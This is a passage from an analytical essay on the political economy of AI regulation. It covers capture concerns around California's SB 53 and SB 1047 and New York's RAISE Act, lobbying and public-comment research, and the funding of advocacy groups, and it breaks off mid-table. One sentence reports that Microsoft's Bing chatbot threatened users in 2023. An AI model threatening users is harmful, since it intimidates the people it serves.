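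The point about customers is only a partial answer, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to want startups that build on its models to prosper but no such reason to help startups that train competing ones. Sacks's claim about responsibility is also weak. The R Street Institute, which shares his concern about capture, counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in a year, far more than one company could plausibly have inspired. Anthropic also supported SB 1047 only cautiously, and only after asking Scott Wiener to weaken it.

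### What the laws ask of small companies

SB 53's exemption for companies with less revenue is hard to explain if Anthropic wanted the law to keep out new competitors. A startup below the revenue threshold escapes the law's main duties, though it must still report critical safety incidents if it trains a model large enough to count as a frontier model, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses notes. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, 14 times the threshold, so a young competitor would have fewer duties than Anthropic.

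The exemption has limits. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for companies, the revenue test includes a developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company may not qualify. The threshold for a model's size counts the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed number of operations will also cover more companies over time. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years. The revenue test would still protect small companies from SB 53's main duties, but a law based on operations alone would gradually cover them.

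Nobody has a reliable figure for what a frontier AI law costs each company. An anonymous, AI-generated *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* estimated that the first year's work would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours, apparently under the stricter version of New York's law. At $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The estimate is weak evidence, but even if it were ten times too low, the cost would still be only about 1 percent of revenue.

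Laws without a size threshold fit the theory of raising rivals' costs much better. California's AB 1018, a 2025 bill on automated systems that make consequential decisions, was so broad that the state's water board warned it could cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, estimated that it could cost a company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. For a business with $3 million in annual sales, that would be 7 to 20 percent of revenue. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or 17 percent of development costs. All these figures are rough, since Rinehart produced his by asking four language models, and AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance cost estimates in general notoriously unreliable. The contrast with frontier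 laws still holds, because it comes mainly from which companies the laws cover.

SB 53 added little to Anthropic's costs, because the company already did most of what the law requires. Any advantage it gained was over other large developers that did less, and this was probably small because its main rivals had similar practices. Safety advocates also wanted careless developers to be forced to publish their safety plans. It was the companies' trade associations, which opposed the bill, that asked California to cover smaller developers. Ball, who is skeptical of AI regulators, observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

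New York's RAISE Act may give companies more opportunities for quiet influence than California's SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulators can write rules to carry out the act, whereas California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Developers under RAISE must also register and disclose corporate information. Large companies can afford to follow New York's rulemaking closely, but few voters will. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement begins only in January 2027, so there is no record to judge yet.

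### Where the companies divide

The accusation of capture is stronger in the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and which compete with the models Anthropic sells access to. By July 2026 other technology companies were supporting an open letter in favor of open-weight models, and some people accused Amodei of wanting to ban these models. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models*, he denied this but called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted the government to crack down on distillation, the use of a frontier model to train a new one.

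Both proposals would help Anthropic commercially. They also have a safety rationale, since a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. How much they would protect Anthropic from competition depends on details such as who pays for the tests and whether a small developer could pass them without a large legal staff.

Open models are one of several issues that divide the industry.

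| Division | One position | Another position |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed and open models** | Anthropic wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models | Amazon's cloud business signed the letter supporting open-weight models |
| **Developers and investors** | Anthropic supported SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 and warns of a cartel |
| **Large laboratories and startups** | Large laboratories can spread fixed costs over more revenue | Many startups opposed SB 1047, but none registered against SB 53 |
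| **Federal and state rules** | OpenAI warned in 2025 that separate state laws would slow innovation | Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, but supports state laws until there is one |

The groups are not unified. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The scope of a bill also affects which companies have a stake in it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 placed duties on developers, providers of computing power and auditors, while SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers. Companies have since carried these divisions into elections by financing opposing super PACs.

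A split of this kind changes a bill's politics. The invented rule would cost each of five companies $40 million. Suppose instead that one of them already does most of what the rule requires. It would pay only $2 million and win back $10 million in sales from competitors that had been skipping the tests, for a net gain of $8 million. The rule was an example of entrepreneurial politics, but with an organized company on each side it moves toward interest-group politics.

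The four opponents still have $160 million at stake, so they can easily outspend the supporter. But the supporter has its own engineers and lawyers, and can tell legislators from experience that the rule is workable. The opponents can then no longer claim to speak for the whole industry.

The drawback of this help for the public is that the company will support the rule only while it benefits. If the sponsor adds an audit that costs the company $12 million, the company's $8 million gain becomes a $4 million loss, and it has reason to oppose the rule. Anthropic registered its support for SB 53 after Wiener had removed the audits. It might have supported the bill with them, but the sequence is what one would expect if a company's own practices limit the rules it will endorse.

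### Ball's worry about other professions

Dean Ball fears that regulation would serve established professions rather than AI companies. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay he wrote while SB 1047 was before the legislature, he argued that these professions would eventually turn an AI regulator against useful products. He assumed that AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers over ten or twenty years, and that regulators respond to pressure from these groups and from the politicians who depend on them.

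He then imagined working at the Frontier Model Division, the agency in early versions of SB 1047. In his scenario, the agency exists to prevent catastrophes, but few occur, and its staff want to show that they are useful. Then parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions demand action. Legislators turn to the agency because it knows the models best. It has no authority over education, but it holds the developers' safety certifications, which rest on vague terms such as "reasonable assurance". It can question the developers, demand records and perhaps help bring a lawsuit. The legislators are pleased and give it more staff and wider powers the following year.

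No step in this story requires corruption or even a badly written law. The story also fits Olson's theory, since the unions are organized and the families who would benefit from cheap tutoring are not. In his 2025 paper, Ball adds health care, finance and the media to the list of likely opponents. He warns that a central regulator would give them one "chokepoint" at which to slow AI down. For instance, they might win a rule requiring licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with their profession's work.

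The argument's weakness is that teachers and doctors can already lobby legislatures and licensing boards for such a rule, without an AI safety agency. Ball acknowledges that the problem will arise however governments regulate AI, but he argues that legislators should settle these conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency. The danger also depends on the agency's powers. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, and SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks, so a teachers' union could do little with it. New York's office is closer to what Ball feared because it can write rules.

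A reader who commented on Ball's essay shared his concerns but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if a scandal breaks and no regulator exists, politicians will pass a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader and worse. A modest law passed beforehand might prevent this. The argument resembles Wilson's view that the politics of a crisis shapes the remedy, and it gives even opponents of regulation a reason to accept a mild version.

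California's experience supports only part of this argument. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Newsom still ordered recommendations for stricter rules, so a modest law did not end the demand for more. But he asked officials to study specific measures, and the legislature did not rush through a sweeping ban. It is impossible to tell from a single case whether SB 53 helped keep the response measured.

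### Is the risk of capture a reason not to regulate?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He describes the harms that captured rules could cause and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. He concludes by calling for caution, which is compatible with passing a law if its design makes capture less likely or less harmful.

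How much caution is appropriate depends on what the law would achieve if it worked. The invented rule for five companies would bring the public $400 million at a cost of $200 million, a net gain of $200 million. Suppose a captured version would bring no benefit and cost society $100 million through weaker competition. If p is the probability of capture, the rule is worth passing when

200 × (1 − p) − 100 × p > 0

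which means when p is below two-thirds. If the net gain from an honest rule were only $20 million, the limit would fall to one-sixth. People who expect AI to cause catastrophes can therefore accept a high risk of capture, while those who consider such fears exaggerated have reason to reject the same law. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, made a related point in reply to a blog post called *AI regulation is unsafe*. He wrote that supporters of rules against catastrophic risk already know regulation can stifle progress or be captured, and complained that the post did not engage with their arguments.

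Industry influence can also keep laws from passing. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no rules, or to weak or lopsided ones. If they are right, refusing to regulate for fear of capture could give companies the result they were lobbying for.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) favors relying on general law instead. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest companies, and that fraud, negligence and breach of contract are already unlawful whatever tools people use. General rules are harder for one industry to shape because they apply to everyone. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. Ball objects that if an AI system enabled 10,000 frauds in a day, leaving the police to pursue each one would give its developer little reason to prevent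 them. A lawsuit is also a poor remedy for a disaster whose damage exceeds the developer's assets.

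## How do AI companies influence the rules?

Companies that want to change a rule can lobby the officials who write it, but they can also influence what those officials know and which problems they consider in the first place. Much of this happens in private. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, Kevin Wei of the research organization RAND and three colleagues therefore interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 and asked which channels of influence mattered most. These came up most often in the 17 interviews:

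| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 15 | Companies steer officials toward certain problems and solutions, often before anyone drafts a rule |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, host dinners and give briefings |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Companies fund researchers and lend them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold some facts about their systems and publicize others |
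| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' technical reputation or social standing |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel of influence and don't measure how well it works. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the study lacks the view of the people who do the lobbying. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. The study counts influence as capture only if the result harms the public interest, but the experts named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. Nearly all agreed on preventing harm, while each of the other goals came up in fewer than half of the interviews.

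### Direct lobbying

One expert said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. Companies also lobby through trade associations, which can present their positions as the consensus of a whole industry, though large members tend to have the most say over those positions.

Federal lobbyists must disclose their clients and the subjects they worked on. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) used these disclosures to count everyone who reported lobbying on artificial intelligence, data centers or autonomous vehicles. They did this work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulating AI.

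| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 |

In counts of AI lobbyists, someone who mentioned AI once in the year counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Much of the growth in their number came from hospitals, banks, manufacturers and other organizations that use AI or worry about it. Intuit, which makes tax software, hired 51 of these lobbyists, more than Amazon did.

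Tanglis and O'Grady measured the industry's share of lobbying by counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 percent. The other 18 percent includes universities and unions as well as advocacy groups, so organizations working mainly for AI safety had a much smaller share. All 30 of the clients with the most lobbyists were companies or business associations, led by the US Chamber of Commerce with 91.

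Spending on AI lobbying is also rising. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put it at a record $130 million in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that AI lobbying brought in more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier. More than 100 clients had hired lobbyists for the first time. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July through September, up 61 percent from the same months of 2025.

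The older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, but that sum covers everything Meta lobbies on. Veeraraghavan and Dinesh classified bills by their titles in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a research poster from Georgetown University. They found that only 11 of the 43 bills Meta lobbied on in 2024 concerned AI, compared with all of the bills OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied on.

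These totals also combine spending by companies that want different things. POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, although an advocate it quotes said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and wants mandatory safety testing, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Lobbying reports omit a great deal, including the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

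### Setting the agenda and supplying expertise

Companies can shape a policy more easily while officials are still deciding what the problem is. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, experts described companies telling officials that regulation would cost the United States its race with China, or that safety comes at the expense of innovation. Companies also host workshops on which harms deserve attention. One researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images had drawn attention away from police and military uses of AI, for which developers tended to disclaim responsibility.

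Companies can also propose remedies. In 2023 Anthropic published rules for handling its riskier models, and leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Some experts feared that such documents would set the terms of later regulation. SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory. That looks like successful agenda setting, but legislators may also copy a company's practice because it is sensible or because a familiar rule is easier to pass.

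Companies have a further advantage because officials depend on them for technical knowledge. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military when the military produces all the statistics. Groups that represent the public but employ no engineers drop out of these discussions. Companies also decide what to reveal. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

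Officials who refused to listen to companies would write worse rules, because companies often know things that nobody else does. But it is hard to tell useful advice from advocacy when the same person offers both. A former staffer recalled a hearing at which people who had once fought cybercrime for the government represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress both real help and points that suited their employer.

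### Hiring between government and industry

Former officials are valuable to companies because they know how decisions are made and who makes them. Political scientists call the movement of staff between government and industry the revolving door. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In France, the former official Cédric O was known as a critic of the technology industry. He then co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision of the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

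Some industry efforts to influence the rules never appear in lobbying records. Tanglis and O'Grady point to Richard Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which strongly influences how data centers get their electricity. His consulting firm represents a data center association in meetings that set the rules of a regional power market, and this representation does not count as lobbying.

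The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered for AI. Two thought it was not yet a major problem. Another expected it to become as common as in the defense industry once AI rules existed, because companies would compete to hire the people who wrote them. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid offending future employers, even if no company asks for a favor.

Companies also help pay for technical staff in government. The former staffer thought technical expertise made congressional offices somewhat less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could be because the staff favor the industry or because they recognize unworkable ideas, and the outcome would look the same either way.

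### Comments on proposed rules

Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Agencies also request comments while still planning a policy. Anyone can respond, and most responses are public, so researchers can study them much more easily than private meetings.

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan and received 10,068 published responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the rest. Companies mostly asked for light regulation, support for American leadership, and federal rules that would override state ones. Advocacy groups and universities asked for protection against harm, respect for civil liberties and copyright, and investment in education. Within the industry, established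 suppliers to businesses tended to stress responsible use, while the AI laboratories, internet platforms and venture capital firms wanted speed. Anthropic was an exception and emphasized safety.

The paper probably understates the gap between business and everyone else. Its "civil society" category combined individuals and nonprofits with trade associations and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase. The model also discarded 485 responses for lacking useful policy content, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!"

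The paper came out a month before the plan, so it could not show whose requests the government granted. Veeraraghavan and Dinesh compared company comments with the finished plan and concluded that it heavily reflected industry preferences and adopted some companies' specific recommendations. However, the plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls, while Google, OpenAI and Meta had wanted looser controls. Their poster gives little detail about how they made these comparisons, and neither study tested whether the plan followed the comments of ordinary citizens.

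The plan's agreement with what companies asked for is also weak evidence that their comments influenced it. President Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership in January, before the White House asked for comments. An administration that already wanted less regulation would have produced a plan that companies liked even if none of them had submitted comments.

A European study gives clearer evidence of what businesses want, but it doesn't measure whether they get it. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyzes 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Businesses, nonprofits, research institutes and unions all had concerns about AI and supported some mandatory rules. But businesses were less worried than the other groups and preferred laxer rules,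 and this difference was greater in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. That fits Olson's and Stigler's theories, since businesses in those countries have more at stake.

### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Large companies might also gain influence by overwhelming regulators with technical material that only they can produce, which legal scholars call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for signs of this in responses to 40 federal requests for comment related to AI. After excluding duplicates, very short comments and unusable files, they used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

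Individual companies cited fewer sources than other organizations did in comments of equal length. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies, so companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

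Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of organization. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations. They are weaker evidence against information capture in general, because a company's main advantage is what it knows about its own products, and it can assert this without citing anything. The title's term "honest broker" means an expert who widens the choices open to officials. Tran and colleagues apply it to civil society groups because they cite many kinds of source. This gives the groups more credit than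 the evidence supports, because a group can cite many sources that all support its own position, and the study did not record what the citations were used to argue.

Tran and colleagues left most of the public's comments out of their study. They excluded 10,452 comments of less than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals, and removed near-identical letters from organized campaigns. In one pair of these letters, an artist and the owner of a small animation business both complained that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. Earlier research had found that such mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. People will evidently write to an agency if it takes a few minutes, but agencies look for data and technical suggestions, which take much longer to prepare.

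Research on subjects other than AI suggests that comments sometimes influence rules. Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, and her colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often mention comments from well-resourced groups to protect a rule in court, while rejecting what those groups asked for.

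### Research funding and "evidence-based" policy

Companies can also influence research long before anyone cites it to a regulator. They pay for laboratories and professorships, and academics who study the largest models often need the companies' computing power. This need not involve dishonesty, because companies can support researchers who already agree with them, as the former staffer told the interviewers for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*. Those researchers then publish more and advise more governments than equally sincere colleagues without such support. Some of the industry's critics have ties to it too. When one researcher asked a small circle of critics at an AI ethics conference who had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, a large share had.

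Such funding matters more if governments wait for research before they act. In 2024 several opponents of strict AI rules called for evidence-based policy, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before they commit heavily to a policy that addresses it. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to hold off on new kinds of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

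This position is reasonable in principle. A rule against an imaginary danger wastes money and may be hard to repeal once an agency and a compliance industry depend on it. Because there is no record of AI catastrophes, estimates of their probability vary enormously, and a legislature that acted on the highest estimates could justify almost any rule.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation prevents governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also difficult to measure, and an unprecedented accident leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew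 nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also compare demands for more evidence before regulating AI to earlier delaying tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar appeals. The tobacco case shows that an industry can use a demand for proof to delay regulation. But the US Surgeon General had already concluded by then that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause mass casualties, so someone who makes the same demand about AI may simply be unconvinced.

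The critics' most specific complaint is that five of the 17 researchers had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's working group. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The working group also recommended disclosure rules, which are hard to reconcile with a strategy of keeping governments ignorant.

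An invented example shows what the two sides really disagree about. Suppose legislators see a 40 percent chance that a risk is real. A rule would bring a net gain of $200 million a year if it is, and a net loss of $100 million a year if it isn't. In millions of dollars, the rule's expected value is

0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20

each year. If a year of research would settle the question, a legislature that waited would give up $20 million. Afterward it would adopt the rule only if the risk were real, which is worth an expected $80 million a year. Waiting is therefore much better than passing a rule that can never be repealed. But passing the rule now and repealing it if the research finds no risk would be better still, because it also captures the first year's $20 million. And if companies keep the necessary data to themselves, the research settles nothing, and waiting loses $20 million every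 year.

The case for waiting to legislate depends on whether a law would be hard to undo and whether evidence would arrive without one. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence, much as the working group did. People who sincerely want more evidence have good reason to support such rules. SB 53 contains rules of this kind, so the trade associations' opposition to it casts some doubt on their sincerity, though they objected partly to which companies it covered.

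### Do the better-funded side's efforts pay off?

Two well-known studies of American politics seem to give opposite answers. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. It compared what the government did with what average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interest groups wanted. Affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had almost none. The estimated effect of business groups was nearly twice that of mass-membership groups.

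*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed, for four years, a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. The side with more money and lobbyists did not reliably win, and most often policy did not change at all.

The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gilens and Page looked at whether policy matched the positions of business groups, not how much those groups spent. Baumgartner and colleagues looked at whether the better-equipped side won, and many issues had wealthy organizations on both sides. They also argued that existing policy reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, which then need only defend it. Gilens and Page's result for average citizens also needs qualifying, because average and affluent Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want even if officials are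 responding to someone else.

AI companies that oppose regulation have had the advantage of defending the status quo, since the United States started with few rules on AI. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation". But most bills in Congress fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so the failure of AI bills doesn't show how many would have passed without the lobbying.

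Companies also choose which bills to fight, so comparing those bills with the ones they ignore is misleading. Suppose 100 bills would regulate AI. Companies ignore 80 of them because each has only a 5 percent chance of passing, and 4 become law. The other 20 would each have a 60 percent chance, but lobbying cuts that to 30 percent, so 6 pass instead of 12. An observer would see that 30 percent of the bills companies fought became law, compared with 5 percent of those they ignored, and might conclude that lobbying was useless, even though it stopped 6 bills from passing.

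Counting how often a company's position prevails can also overstate its influence, because the company may announce support for bills already certain to pass. Meetings and donations are no better as a measure, since an official may listen to a lobbyist and then vote as planned. Successive drafts of a bill offer more convincing evidence when a sponsor changes a provision soon after companies object to it and no one else has asked for the change. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53, which legislative staff attributed to opponents' concerns, come close to this pattern.

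## Who acts for the dispersed public, and with whose money?

An AI company can pay its lobbyists out of revenue. A campaign on the public's behalf has no such income, and it needs money before it has members who could contribute. Foundations and rich individuals often provide that money, which helps explain how a bill like SB 1047 could get so far without a disaster to rouse voters. Relying on these donors also lets opponents question whether the campaigners represent the public.

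### How groups form despite free riding

Olson's theory implies that groups for diffuse interests should be rare, yet Washington and Sacramento have many of them. In 1969 the political scientist Robert Salisbury offered an explanation that treats a group's organizer as a kind of business owner, who invests time and money in creating benefits to exchange for members' dues. The benefits might be cheap insurance, the company of like-minded people or the satisfaction of supporting a cause. The organizer gets a salary and a position, and the group lasts as long as both sides find the exchange worthwhile. According to Sabatier, in *Interest Group Membership and Organization*, Salisbury considered organizers critical but, like Olson, thought they acted mainly out of material self-interest.

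Salisbury's organizer still has to pay the group's first bills. Suppose a new group needs $600,000 for its first year, and each member pays $30 in dues but costs $10 to recruit and serve. The group needs 30,000 members to break even, and it has to start recruiting them from among strangers before it can afford staff. Five companies could start a trade association with the same budget by paying $120,000 each.

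Jack Walker of the University of Michigan found that most interest groups start with a patron's help. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) reports on a survey of 564 national associations. Of the citizen groups, which anyone could join regardless of occupation, 89 percent had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 percent of the groups from profit-making industries. Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68 percent had start-up gifts from individuals and 39 percent had foundation grants.

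Many citizen groups never became self-supporting. In 1980 the average citizen group got 47 percent of its revenue from dues, publications and conferences, and 43 percent from outside gifts and grants. For industry groups the figures were 89 and 3 percent. Few citizen groups relied on selective incentives, the members-only benefits that Olson emphasized. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister organization for teachers grew from about 750,000 members to 13 million between 1965 and 1979 by offering insurance and discounts, but only about 15 percent of citizen groups offered insurance.

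Walker surveyed only groups that had survived until 1980, so he could not say how many attempts to form a group had failed for lack of a patron or despite having one. He also left out unions and individual companies. Still, *Resources and Agendas*, a later review of his work, also says that citizen groups rely disproportionately on individual donors and foundations. Funding does not fully explain what organizers do with it, and *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996) argued that scholars had studied members and patrons while virtually ignoring organizers.

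Patrons tend to support groups that agree with them. In Walker's survey, 46 percent of groups with government funding wanted government to do more, compared with 21 percent of the others. The survey can't show whether patrons choose sympathetic groups or groups adjust their views to please patrons. Losing a patron can destroy a group. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student organization of the 1960s, relied mainly on grants from the United Auto Workers. When it became too extreme for the union, the union stopped its grants, and the organization's national staff collapsed almost immediately.

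### The organizations behind California's bills

In California, a legislator authors a bill, and outside organizations can "sponsor" it by helping to draft and promote it. Scott Wiener, who authored SB 1047 and SB 53, became interested in AI partly by attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology's future. SB 1047 had three sponsors, and each contributed something different, according to the supporters' account published by Astral Codex Ten.

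| Sponsor of SB 1047 | What it is | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| **Center for AI Safety Action Fund** | Lobbying arm of a research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks | Technical expertise and a focus on catastrophic risk |
| **Encode Justice**, now Encode | Youth organization that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, at age 15 | Young activists, and later members of the actors' union |
| **Economic Security California Action** | Part of a progressive group concerned with who benefits from the economy | The CalCompute proposal for a public computing cluster |

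For SB 53, the Secure AI Project, a newer nonprofit, took the place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

These organizations are small. Encode had three full-time employees in 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Revanur was not one of them because she was still in college. Three people could help a senator write a bill and then spend months looking for allies, but they could not have collected small donations from millions of Californians.

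Outsiders can trace only part of the sponsors' funding, because US law does not require nonprofits of this kind to publish their donors' names, though some grantmakers publish their grants. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars in 2022 and 2023. Another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, helped start the Economic Security Project, the national organization to which the California sponsor belongs. Walker found the same pattern of rich individuals paying for risky new ventures.

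The sponsors also faced criticism over financial ties to AI companies. Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, and opponents accused him of a conflict of interest over his stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety business. He gave up the stake, and he says he also turned down $20 million in xAI shares. A policy entrepreneur who gives up money to keep a reputation doesn't fit Salisbury's picture of material self-interest very well, but the case doesn't refute that picture, because reputation is useful to a lobbyist.

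Unions add members, whose dues fund the union whether or not any foundation likes its position on AI. Legislators already know that unions can help or hurt them in elections. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also brought fame. More than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, came out for SB 1047 in the week before the veto (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Parents' and youth groups also endorsed the bill, and few legislators want to appear indifferent to children's safety. But these groups worry more about chatbots and social media than about biological weapons.

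SB 1047's supporters thought they lost because their opponents had been building political influence for decades. Their anonymous account singles out Ron Conway, an investor and one of Governor Newsom's biggest donors, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. They could not show that Conway changed the governor's mind. But they identified a real handicap for new groups, which can hire staff within months if a patron pays but cannot quickly build up ten years of political favors.

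### What did the polls on SB 1047 measure?

Supporters of SB 1047 often cited a national poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters favored the bill. Economic Security Project Action, whose California branch was a sponsor of the bill, paid for the poll and announced it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) while the bill was on Newsom's desk. In YouGov's results, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), the shares for signing and rejecting the bill add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently could not answer "not sure".

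The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, ran several polls in California. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from July, described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm, and gave arguments from both sides. Its *Poll* from early August found somewhat higher support. The same month, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey with the opposite result, which Rosenblatt (2024) reported for the polling firm Bold Decision in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. In September, AIPI tried to settle the argument by writing its questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. It published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

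| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July | California voters | 59% | 20% | 75% |
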